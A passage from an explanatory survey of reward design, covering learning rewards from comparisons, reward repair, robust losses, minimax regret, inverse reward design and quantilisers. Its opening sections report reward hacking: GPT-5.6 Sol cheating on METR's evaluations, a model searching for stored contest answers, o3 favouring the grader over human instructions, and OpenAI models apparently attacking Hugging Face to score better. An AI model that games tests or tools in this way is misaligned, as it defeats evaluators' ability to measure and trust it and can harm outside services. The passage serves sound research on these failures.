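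The scoring programs would have given these solutions high scores, but that doesn't fully explain why the model produced them because, as METR points out, a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. METR infers that the model carried over a habit from training, where similar exploits earned reward. In one set of runs that supports this inference, the model often wrongly assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored where it could reach them, and it wrote code to look for them. The search could not have raised its score, since there was nothing to find, so the behaviour looks more like a habit than a correct solution to the written objective.

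The more important question is therefore whether the training objective rewarded cheating, and outsiders usually can't inspect that objective. Rogero describes a case where the developer did trace the cause. Several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. In April 2026 OpenAI explained that it had trained a reward model, a program that scores outputs, to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and that this program gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The written objective did reward the behaviour, but OpenAI also trained later models on the resulting outputs, so the habit spread through the training data as well as the reward.

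Another study in Rogero's review tests this almost directly. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program each prefer, then examined what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. This is expected if training had rewarded agreement with the grader over agreement with people, but the result doesn't show which rewards produced the tendency.

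Rogero also includes a case from medicine. Zech and colleagues trained a model to recognise pneumonia in X-rays, and it learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. It did much worse on scans from elsewhere. The failure came from the training data, in which the hospital was a useful clue, and had little to do with the objective, which rewarded the correct diagnoses doctors want. Rogero calls this reward hacking too, but rewriting the objective would not fix the cause.

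Such behaviour affected METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tried to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended mainly on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

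| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the suspect runs left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of ability. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article by the news outlet Transformer, compares the 11.3-hour estimate with those for other models and places Sol roughly level with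 Claude Opus 4.6.

The automatic scores would have credited many of the exploits, but METR gave no credit to those it detected. The reward used to train the model is a third objective, and it isn't public. The evaluation therefore shows that the automatic scores were misspecified as measures of ability. It makes a similar fault in the training reward plausible but can't confirm it. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts may also affect how often a model cheats. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

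If Krakovna and colleagues are right about stronger algorithms, more capable models should exploit their scores more often. Rogero finds that newer models use more elaborate methods, and describes how OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to do better on tests they had been assigned. The evidence on frequency is mixed. Cursor, a software company, found that more capable models generally exploited their scores more often, except for the GPT models. The same was true on ImpossibleBench, a test that tempts models to cheat, except for the Claude models. More capable models did so less often on SpecBench, another benchmark. More capable models can use a wider range of loopholes, but how often they use them also depends on the task and on how their developers trained them.

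## Learning the function from comparisons instead of writing it

A designer can show the client pairs of trajectories, ask which is better, and let a program find a function that predicts the answers. Developers use this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots and robots. It saves the client from having to think about numbers and the designer from having to pick weights. But many functions can fit the same answers, and the designer's other choices determine which one the program finds.

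### From answers to weights

The standard method assumes that people usually choose the better option, and that they make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, the probability that the client prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G(A) − G(B)))),

where G is the return. If the two returns are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points to 95 per cent. The Elo ratings of chess players predict the results of games in a similar way.

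The program looks for the function that makes the client's answers most probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −ln P over all the answers, where P is the probability the function assigns to each one. An answer assigned a probability of 95 per cent adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one assigned 5 per cent adds about 3.

Suppose a taxi's utility function has two weights, *a* and *b*. A trip loses *a* points for every ten minutes of delay and *b* points for every hard stop. The operator answers two questions four times each, with other questions mixed in.

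| First trip | Second trip | Operator preferred the first trip |
|---|---|---|
| On time, one hard stop | Ten minutes late, no hard stops | 3 times out of 4 |
| On time, two hard stops | Ten minutes late, no hard stops | 1 time out of 4 |

The first trip leads by a − b points in the first question and by a − 2b in the second. The best fit gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, which correspond to leads of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and −1.10. So

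a − b = 1.10 and a − 2b = −1.10,

which gives b = 2.20 and a = 3.30. The loss is 4.5, compared with 5.5 when both weights are zero. According to this function, a ten-minute delay is as bad as one and a half hard stops. The function also predicts answers to new questions. For example, the operator should prefer an on-time trip with two hard stops to a smooth trip that is twenty minutes late about 90 per cent of the time.

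### The backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train neural networks. An agent practised on the current estimate of the reward while a person compared pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and the program refitted the reward to all the answers so far.

In their best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task. That function, printed in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), multiplies the robot's backward rotation by 1 + 0.3 × height and adds two smaller terms for joint motion and sliding backwards. It worked, but OpenAI calls the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the learned one. The comparison is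 informal, with only one function of each kind, and the researchers judged the backflips themselves. Still, it shows why the method is attractive, since people can recognise a good backflip without being able to say how much its height should count.

Christiano and colleagues also tested tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced agents that nearly matched those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons per game gave mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The human results come from a single training run per task, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

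### Different functions, same answers

In the taxi example, the operator's inconsistency helped to determine the weights. Suppose the operator had answered each question the same way all four times, preferring one hard stop to the delay and the delay to two hard stops. These answers imply only that a is between b and 2b. For any ratio in that range, the program can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by making both weights larger. But a smooth trip that is twenty minutes late beats an on-time trip with three hard stops if a = 11 and b = 10, and loses to it if a = 19 and b = 10.

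This is a particular problem for rare disasters because always preferring a completed trip to a crash doesn't determine how large the crash penalty should be. A standard gamble measures the penalty by the risk of a crash the operator would accept, while the Bradley–Terry model estimates it from how often the operator's choices between the same outcomes vary, and the two results can differ.

Comparisons between clips of equal length also don't determine the zero point of the rewards, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Adding one point per second raises both clips' returns by the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But it can change the agent's behaviour if runs vary in length. A taxi with this extra reward earns 300 more points by arriving five minutes later. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero and gave all runs in a task the same length, so this problem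 didn't arise in their experiments.

The fit also depends on what the program assumes about how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questions the assumption that people judge a clip only by the rewards collected during it. Suppose a taxi loses one point per minute until it reaches the airport. Two clips each begin ten minutes from the airport and last two minutes. The taxi drives towards the airport in one and away from it in the other. It loses two points in both, so the usual model predicts that the operator is equally likely to prefer either clip.

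Their alternative is to score each clip by its regret. When chance plays no part, this is

regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest return the taxi can still earn from that point. Driving towards the airport has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Driving away has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. If regret replaces return in the Bradley–Terry formula, the operator prefers the first clip with a probability of 98 per cent, which seems much more realistic.

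Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did and led to policies that better matched people's preferences. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward function with the right set of best policies. Comparisons based on summed reward may not when people never make mistakes, when runs can have different lengths, or when each clip contains a single step. The hard stops and the extra point per second are examples of the first two.

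The regret model assumes that the client can recognise good driving and prefers a sensible decision with an unlucky result to a foolish one that works out by luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge clips by either the decisions or the results, and that training or the design of the questions influences which they use. A designer therefore has to choose instructions that match the model.

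*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if people judge by regret but are assumed to judge by summed reward, the program learns each step's "optimal advantage", which is the step's regret with the sign reversed. In a task without chance or discounting, this equals the step's reward plus V(end) − V(start). Adding that difference is potential-based shaping, so an exact fit leaves the best policies unchanged. But each step of perfect driving then earns exactly zero, and if a small error raises that above zero, the taxi gains by never arriving.

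### Correcting the designer's function

A designer who already has a rough function can use comparisons to repair it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR:

1. Train an agent on the current function.
2. Collect runs from this agent and from a reference policy, such as an existing controller. Ask the client to compare each of the agent's runs with each of the reference runs.
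3. Fit a correction to the reward for each step, so that the original function plus the correction predicts all the answers so far.
4. Train an agent on the corrected function and repeat.

The loss adds two penalties to the cross-entropy. The first discourages changes to the returns of runs that the original function already ranked correctly. When the function ranked a pair wrongly, the second encourages the program to lower the worse run's return instead of raising the better run's. The second penalty suits loopholes, where the original function overrates something.

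An example adapted from the paper shows how this reduces the number of questions. A taxi can stop in 100 places at an airport. The designer's function puts the ambulance bay first and the taxi rank second, while the operator considers the taxi rank best. The reference taxi always stops in the car park. After a single comparison, PBRR lowers the ambulance bay below the car park and changes nothing else, so the taxi moves to the taxi rank. A program that compared random pairs of places would need 50 comparisons on average to reach one that included the ambulance bay.

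The method can also stop too early. If the function had ranked a distant bus stop second, and the operator liked it better than the car park, every later comparison would have confirmed the function's ranking, and the taxi would have kept using the bus stop. The paper proves that once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy, but not that it reaches the best policy. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the answers contain no mistakes and follow regret.

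The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with flawed reward functions.

| Task | Flaw in the written function | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
| Controlling self-driving cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed, so the cars block the slip road | 361 |
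| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Rewards tomatoes that only look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than every rival method on three of the tasks. On the motorway task, it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. In a larger set of runs, no rival significantly outperformed it on any task after the first round.

However, two rounds of the pandemic task still require 12,482 comparisons, or about 35 hours of work at ten seconds each. The client could save time by ranking runs, since each round involves only 158 different ones. In the experiments, a program, not a person, generated the answers from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which is exactly how PBRR assumes the client chooses. Performance on the tomato task got worse when the answers were noisier, so that a pair with a 90 per cent chance of being judged correctly now had a 75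 per cent chance.

PBRR also needs the designer's reward function to contain some information about the goal, though the function can be badly wrong. With a random reward function in its place, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task. A random reference policy, however, worked about as well as a sensible one.

### Allowing for wrong answers

With cross-entropy, a few mistaken answers can have a large effect, because the loss keeps growing as the function disagrees more strongly with an answer. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Muslimani and colleagues instead turn the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient into a loss, which they call Soft-TAC:

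loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B))).

Here y is 1 if the client prefers A and −1 if the client prefers B, and α controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in return. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, a single answer can't contribute more than 2 to the loss before averaging.

Their paper illustrates the difference with five items that have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program has to learn one weight w, which it multiplies by the value to get the reward. Four answers correctly prefer the higher of two neighbouring values, while one wrongly prefers 2 to 4. With cross-entropy, the wrong answer balances the four correct ones when

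4 / (1 + e^w) = 2 / (1 + e^(−2w)),

which gives w ≈ 0.53. With Soft-TAC, the correct answers always pull harder, so the weight keeps growing. It reached about 2.3 in the researchers' training run. Both weights rank the five items correctly, so the larger one is an advantage only if the reward function has other terms to compete with.

The paper proves that mistakes don't change the best solution under Soft-TAC in the limit of very large α. The reason is that the losses for the two possible answers to a question always add up to 2. If the correct answer gives a loss of L and the client gets the question wrong with probability η, the expected loss is

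(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η.

As long as η is below one half, a lower L gives a lower expected loss, so the same function has the lowest expected loss with or without mistakes. The proof also works if the error rate varies between questions, provided one of the candidate functions fits every correct answer. The researchers trained with α = 1, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their experiments.

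| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

The difference between the two losses was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo. On the other three tasks, both learned rewards did much worse than the default. For Lunar Lander, practitioners had also tuned the weights by hand. Soft-TAC's weights did significantly better than the ones they tuned without the coefficient and about as well as the ones they tuned with it.

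In Gran Turismo, the program learned only the weight for progress along the track and kept the others fixed, so the size of that weight mattered. Soft-TAC set it to 7, and cross-entropy set it to 0.5. The 1,429 comparisons came from recorded lap times, so they contained no human errors. Soft-TAC's advantage came from discounting comparisons that the function couldn't fit.

That can also be a disadvantage. If the taxi's function has no term for the ambulance bay, the operator's objection to parking there is another comparison the function can't fit. Soft-TAC may treat the objection as noise, even though the designer could learn from it which term is missing.

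### Optimising a learned function too far

A learned function has errors that an optimiser can exploit, just as a written one does. As an agent optimises a learned reward, its true performance typically rises for a while and then falls, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes.

More recent evidence comes from experiments with PBRR, in which researchers trained new agents on the repaired functions for longer than the agents had trained during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved on the motorway task and improved on the pandemic task, but it eventually deteriorated on the insulin task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore recommends training new agents for about as long as during the repair. The researchers could see the decline because they had the true reward, but a designer without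 it would see only a rising score.

More comparisons don't necessarily solve the problem. On the tomato task, the method that learned a reward from scratch had 1,800 comparisons, many of which showed that visiting more tomatoes was better. It learned to reward the agent every time it entered a square with a tomato, but the true reward counts only the first visit. The agent stayed with one tomato, much as participant 25's agent in Hungry Thirsty stayed at the water.

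### When the client is a language model

Researchers have also used comparisons to find out what language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described pairs of outcomes in words and required a model to choose one from each pair. They fitted the choices with a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ:

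P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and the larger models' preferences contained fewer circles.

A good fit shows that the choices are consistent for questions of a particular form. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences language models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Forced choices can also hide a habit of always picking the first option. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, so a model with that habit chooses each outcome half the time, and the fit records it as indifferent. To find out whether the utilities reflect more than the wording, a designer would have to fit them separately for several wordings and compare the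 results, as researchers have done with different ways of questioning people.

### Which cases, whose answers and what kind of function

A designer who doesn't set the weights by hand still has to choose which cases to compare. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, some agents in the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The early clips hadn't covered the situations the agents reached later. Asking for comparisons throughout training reduced this problem. The researchers also tried to choose useful comparisons by training several reward predictors and showing people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

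Someone also has to decide who makes the comparisons and what they can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to be holding the object, and the people comparing the videos approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. In the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for using too much force in the joints, because people can't see force in a video. A client who cared about force couldn't have expressed that preference by comparing clips.

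If several people answer, they may disagree. For Hopper and Reacher, Muslimani and colleagues had ratings from six or seven people per task and trained a separate reward function for each person. That way they didn't have to decide whose preferences should count for more, but an operator with one taxi and many passengers does.

The kind of function also matters. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes an attempt to teach the one-legged robot a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward that depended only on the robot's current state and action failed because it could not count rotations. A neural network that used the history of the movement succeeded. No number of comparisons could have taught the robot to flip twice until the designer realised that the history mattered.

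## Making decisions with a function that may be wrong

Some errors will probably remain after every check, whether the designer writes the utility function or learns it from comparisons. The designer can limit the damage by changing how the machine uses the function. For example, the machine can guard against the worst outcome, allow for several possible functions, or stay close to behaviour that people already trust. Each method protects against particular errors and has its own drawbacks.

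### Planning for the worst outcome

LaValle remarks in *9.5.1.3 Constructing a utility function* that worst-case analysis would have avoided most of the problems. This is plausible because the method needs little information. The planner ignores probabilities and picks the plan whose worst result is best.

Suppose a taxi can take three roads to the airport. Two operators rank the possible outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: on time, ten minutes late, a damaged wheel, thirty minutes late, a missed flight. Operator A's utilities for these outcomes are 1, 0.83, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Operator B cares mostly about avoiding a missed flight, so operator B's utilities are 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.

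| Road | Possible outcomes | Worst outcome | Expected utility for A | Expected utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | On time (90%) or missed flight (10%) | Missed flight | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ring road | Ten minutes late (50%) or thirty minutes late (50%) | Thirty minutes late | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gravel track | On time (50%) or damaged wheel (50%) | Damaged wheel | 0.80 | 0.99 |

A planner that maximises expected utility takes the motorway for A and the gravel track for B, so the designer has to know the numbers. Worst-case analysis selects the gravel track for both, because a damaged wheel is the mildest of the three worst outcomes. Only the order of the outcomes matters. If f is any function that rises with u, then

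min f(u) = f(min u),

so the same plan wins whichever set of numbers the designer uses. The designer doesn't need standard gambles, and the client doesn't have to satisfy the independence or continuity axioms. At most seven simple comparisons put five outcomes in order.

The method therefore covers errors in the size of utilities and in probabilities. For operator A, this reduces expected utility by 0.1, the difference between the motorway and the gravel track. Long lists are still a problem because sorting all 9,765,625 outcomes of the ten-attribute taxi trip could take more than 200 million comparisons, though the designer can skip any outcome that none of the available plans could produce.

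A mistake in the order of outcomes does matter. If an operator actually thinks a damaged wheel is worse than a thirty-minute delay, the taxi should take the ring road. Worst-case analysis doesn't help with a missing attribute either. If the function ignores the ambulance bay, the worst outcome of stopping there is an on-time arrival, so even the most cautious planner chooses to stop there.

Worst-case reasoning also depends on which results the designer counts as possible. *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (LaValle, 2020) describes a sonar that measures a robot's distance from a wall but occasionally misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the designer allows for that error, worst-case reasoning can always conclude that the sonar is useless, but ignoring the error means the robot's performance isn't actually guaranteed. The taxi has the same problem with collisions.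 Any road could end in one, so if collisions count, every road has the same worst outcome and the taxi stays in the garage. For the taxi to leave, the designer has to decide that collisions are too unlikely to count, which is a judgement about probability.

LaValle also imagines a friend who offers either 1 euro or a cheque for 1,000 euros that might bounce. Under worst-case analysis, one takes the euro, even if the friend is rich and reliable. Someone maximising the expected payoff would take the euro only if they thought the cheque had more than a 99.9 per cent chance of bouncing. LaValle points out that one can find probabilities that would justify virtually any worst-case decision in this way. A designer who uses worst-case analysis is in effect assuming that the worst is very likely, and needs a reason to assume that.

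### Regret across several possible functions

Taking the euro looks foolish because it loses the person 999 euros if the cheque is good, while taking the cheque loses them only 1 euro if it bounces. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, which here is the cheque. According to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012), the statistician Leonard Savage suggested this rule without endorsing it. Boutilier and his co-authors use it when the designer is unsure of the client's utility function.

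The designer keeps a set U of all the functions that fit the client's answers so far. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define the maximum regret of a plan x as

MR(x) = max [u(x′) − u(x)],

where the maximum is over every function u in U and every available plan x′. The machine then chooses the plan with the lowest maximum regret.

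Suppose a fast road gives an even chance of arriving on time or missing the flight, while a slow road always gets there ten minutes late. The operator's answers leave three possible utility values for the ten-minute delay.

| Plan | Utility if the delay is worth 0.45 | If 0.7 | If 0.9 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Slow road | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

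A planner that looked only at the lowest utility would take the fast road to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.05, and would miss half the flights. Minimax regret selects the slow road, which loses the operator at most 0.05 if one of the three functions is right.

That limit depends on how the designer scales the functions. Every function in the table assigns 0 to a missed flight and 1 to an on-time arrival. If the delay could be worth as little as 0.2, the slow road's largest regret rises to 0.3, still below the fast road's 0.4. But if the designer divides each loss by the gap in utility between a missed flight and a ten-minute delay, the largest regret becomes 1.5 for the slow road and 0.44 for the fast road, so the fast road is the better choice. A utility function has no natural unit, so comparing losses under different functions requires a choice of scale that the client's answers may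 not settle.

When the largest regret is too high, the program asks about a number that affects the difference between the plan it currently recommends and the plan that could beat it by the most. This resembles Chajewska and colleagues' adaptive questioning but needs no database of other people's utilities. *UCP-Networks* (2013) describes minimax regret as reasonable when the designer has no information about which functions are more likely, and cautions that the question with the best worst-case answer may not be the best one to ask.

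Braziunas and Boutilier tested the approach on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. A generalised additive model reduced the utility function to 378 numbers. Most of their questioning strategies lowered the largest regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, and the program took about a second to update its recommendation. Only strategies that included questions about complete outcomes brought the regret to zero. However, the 20 clients were simulated, and the program started with information about which attributes could interact.

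Regan and Boutilier did the same for reward functions. In random environments with 50 unknown rewards, their program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. Most of the rewards were still known only vaguely, with the total width of their ranges at 68 per cent of its original value. A strategy that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem about dividing computing resources between two servers, the program brought regret almost to zero within 200 questions about only 12 per cent of the 900 rewards.

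Computing the regret can be a bottleneck. Regan and Boutilier could calculate it exactly only for small environments, so they also used an approximation with an average error well under 10 per cent. But the approximation can understate the regret, so its result is not a guaranteed upper limit.

Wrong answers are a bigger worry, because each answer rules out part of U and a single mistake can remove the client's real function. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work, along with the problem of clients who confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. Participant 25 confused the two in Hungry Thirsty, and a client who did the same here would give the program misleading answers that are consistent with each other.

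Minimax regret accounts for numbers that the designer knows are uncertain. Like other adaptive questioning, it can't reveal an attribute that every candidate function leaves out.

### Treating the written function as evidence

A designer who forgets the ambulance bay has probably been thinking about places without one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The function should work well in those situations, but the robot has much less reason to rely on it elsewhere.

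They assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the intended weights are w is then

P(w | written function, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, meaning how likely those weights seemed beforehand. φ lists the average features of the runs that the written function produces in training, such as how much grass the robot crosses, so w·φ is the value of those runs under the intended weights. A larger β means more confidence in the designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function the designer could have written. Without it, weights that made every run look good would seem likely whichever function the designer wrote.

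In a small version of the taxi problem, an on-time trip earns 10 points. Stopping at the taxi rank loses 2 points for the extra time, and stopping in the ambulance bay loses none. The intended function either subtracts 10 points for using the bay or doesn't, and both seem equally likely at first. The designer has written a function without the penalty. The table uses β = 0.5 and assumes the taxi finds the best plan.

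| Where the designer pictured the taxi | Chance of omitting the penalty if the bay matters | Chance of omitting it if the bay doesn't matter | Resulting probability that the bay matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airport without an ambulance bay | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An airport with an ambulance bay | 1.8% | 73% | 2.4% |

Both versions produce the same trips at an airport without a bay, so the missing penalty gives the taxi no information about what the designer wants. If the airport had a bay, a designer who cared about it would almost certainly have penalised stopping there.

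The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Averaging isn't always enough, because if unfamiliar ground is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 points, its average is 0 and the robot may drive straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample likely functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample.

This brings back the problem of the zero point. Suppose one function gives route A 4 points and route B 1, while another gives A 2 points and B 3. A has the higher worst score, 2 against B's 1. But if the designer first subtracts B's score from both routes' scores under each function, B always scores 0, A scores 3 or −1, and B wins. The reference route wins unless another route beats it under every function. Of the three reference points tested, typical behaviour from training worked best, probably because the test maps were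 similar to the training maps.

The experiment used Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the designer hadn't considered. The experiment compared how often a robot that took the written function literally and one that used inverse reward design entered the lava.

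In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. It inferred that no weight on lava would have changed its behaviour in training, so it didn't rely on the weight it had. Another version had two sensors that agreed in training, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions it avoided lava much more reliably than the literal robot.

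In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The cautious robot still avoided lava well when the reward depended directly on those numbers. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labeled lava as a target before the reward was calculated.

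Inverse reward design can account for an attribute the designer forgot, but only if the robot's features represent it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain encoded by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum of those values comes close to the true reward. The prior also has to give the right function some probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers make independent, random errors, but a real designer might repeat the same mistake everywhere.

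A robot that avoids whatever it hasn't seen is too cautious, because it will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. It also needs a lot of computation, since it has to solve a planning problem for each candidate function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

### Searching for situations that expose a mistake

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the robot's uncertainty about the intended function to choose situations for the designer to check. The designer writes a function for a few situations, and the program works out which functions the designer might plausibly have intended. It then searches a large set of simulated situations for the one that should reduce this uncertainty most, usually one where the plausible functions lead to different behaviour. The designer watches what the robot does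 there and revises the function, and the program updates its estimate.

For instance, two functions may produce the same driving on an open road but different driving near a traffic cone, with one passing closer than the other. The program would show the designer a road where the difference matters. This is still trial and error, but the designer doesn't have to wait for such a road to turn up.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features. With simulated designers, the situations the program chose led to better functions than situations chosen at random or those with the most traffic and cones near the car. In one case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

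The researchers also asked 14 robotics experts to revise functions over four rounds with each way of choosing situations. Functions revised using the program's situations led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road. The program also found bad driving that broke none of the rules, including narrow escapes. All the experts came from the researchers' own institution, and the task was much simpler than real traffic, but at least people wrote the functions.

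He and Dragan offer no guarantee that the program will find a given error. It can propose only situations that the simulator can produce, so an airport simulator without an ambulance bay will never reveal the missing penalty. Even if some simulated airports have a bay, a program with no feature for it can't identify those airports as informative, so it would propose one only by luck. If it did, the designer could see the taxi blocking the bay and add the feature. The program could then reanalyze all the earlier designs with the new feature included.

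### Optimising only up to a point

The methods so far are meant to allow for errors in the function. A designer can also limit how hard the machine searches for a high score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a program called a quantiliser that does this. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that must make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

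A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the trips a good human driver would make. It ranks these plans by the written function, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with the same relative frequencies as in the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks a random trip from the tenth that the function ranks highest.

Let p(x) be the probability of plan x under the trusted distribution, and Q(x) its probability under the quantiliser. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes the surviving plans 1/q times as likely and rules out the rest, so Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every plan. If h(x) is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative, then

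Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ Σ [p(x)/q] h(x) = (1/q) Σ p(x)h(x).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was under the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't use the written function, so the limit holds for harms the function leaves out and for harms nobody has thought of. Suppose the human driver blocks the ambulance bay on one trip in 10,000, and the written function gives those trips the highest scores.

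| Fraction q | How often the taxi blocks the bay | Average rank of its trips by written score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the driver) | 1 trip in 10,000 | Top 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 trip in 1,000 | Top 5% |
| 0.01 | 1 trip in 100 | Top 0.5% |
| 0.0001 | Every trip | Top 0.005% |

A simpler program gives a similar guarantee. It samples 100 of the driver's trips and picks the one with the highest score. It can pick a trip only if that trip is in the sample, so it is at most 100 times as likely as the driver to take any given trip.

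The taxi gives up most of what a stronger search could gain, and it can't do anything the driver would never do. The designer also needs good evidence about the trusted distribution, because multiplying a serious risk by 10 may already be unacceptable. For example, if the driver has one fatal crash in 100 million trips, the taxi with q = 0.01 could have up to one in a million.

The quantiliser also has to choose the plan for a whole trip at once. If it instead chooses from the top tenth of the driver's actions at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely, which makes the limit useless.

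### Guarding against every reward with the same correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* combines a limit on unfamiliar behaviour with worst-case reasoning about the reward. Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the written one under a reference policy, and look for the policy whose worst-case reward across these functions is highest. This amounts to maximising the gain guaranteed by their formula, which uses r, the gain in written reward g, and the difference d from the reference policy's behaviour. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 keeps d at or below 99.

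Suppose a taxi can adopt a cautious policy with g = 1 and d = 2, or a bold one with g = 3 and d = 99.

| Assumed correlation r | Guaranteed change, cautious policy | Guaranteed change, bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.46 | −1.44 |
| 0.99 | +0.85 | +1.63 |

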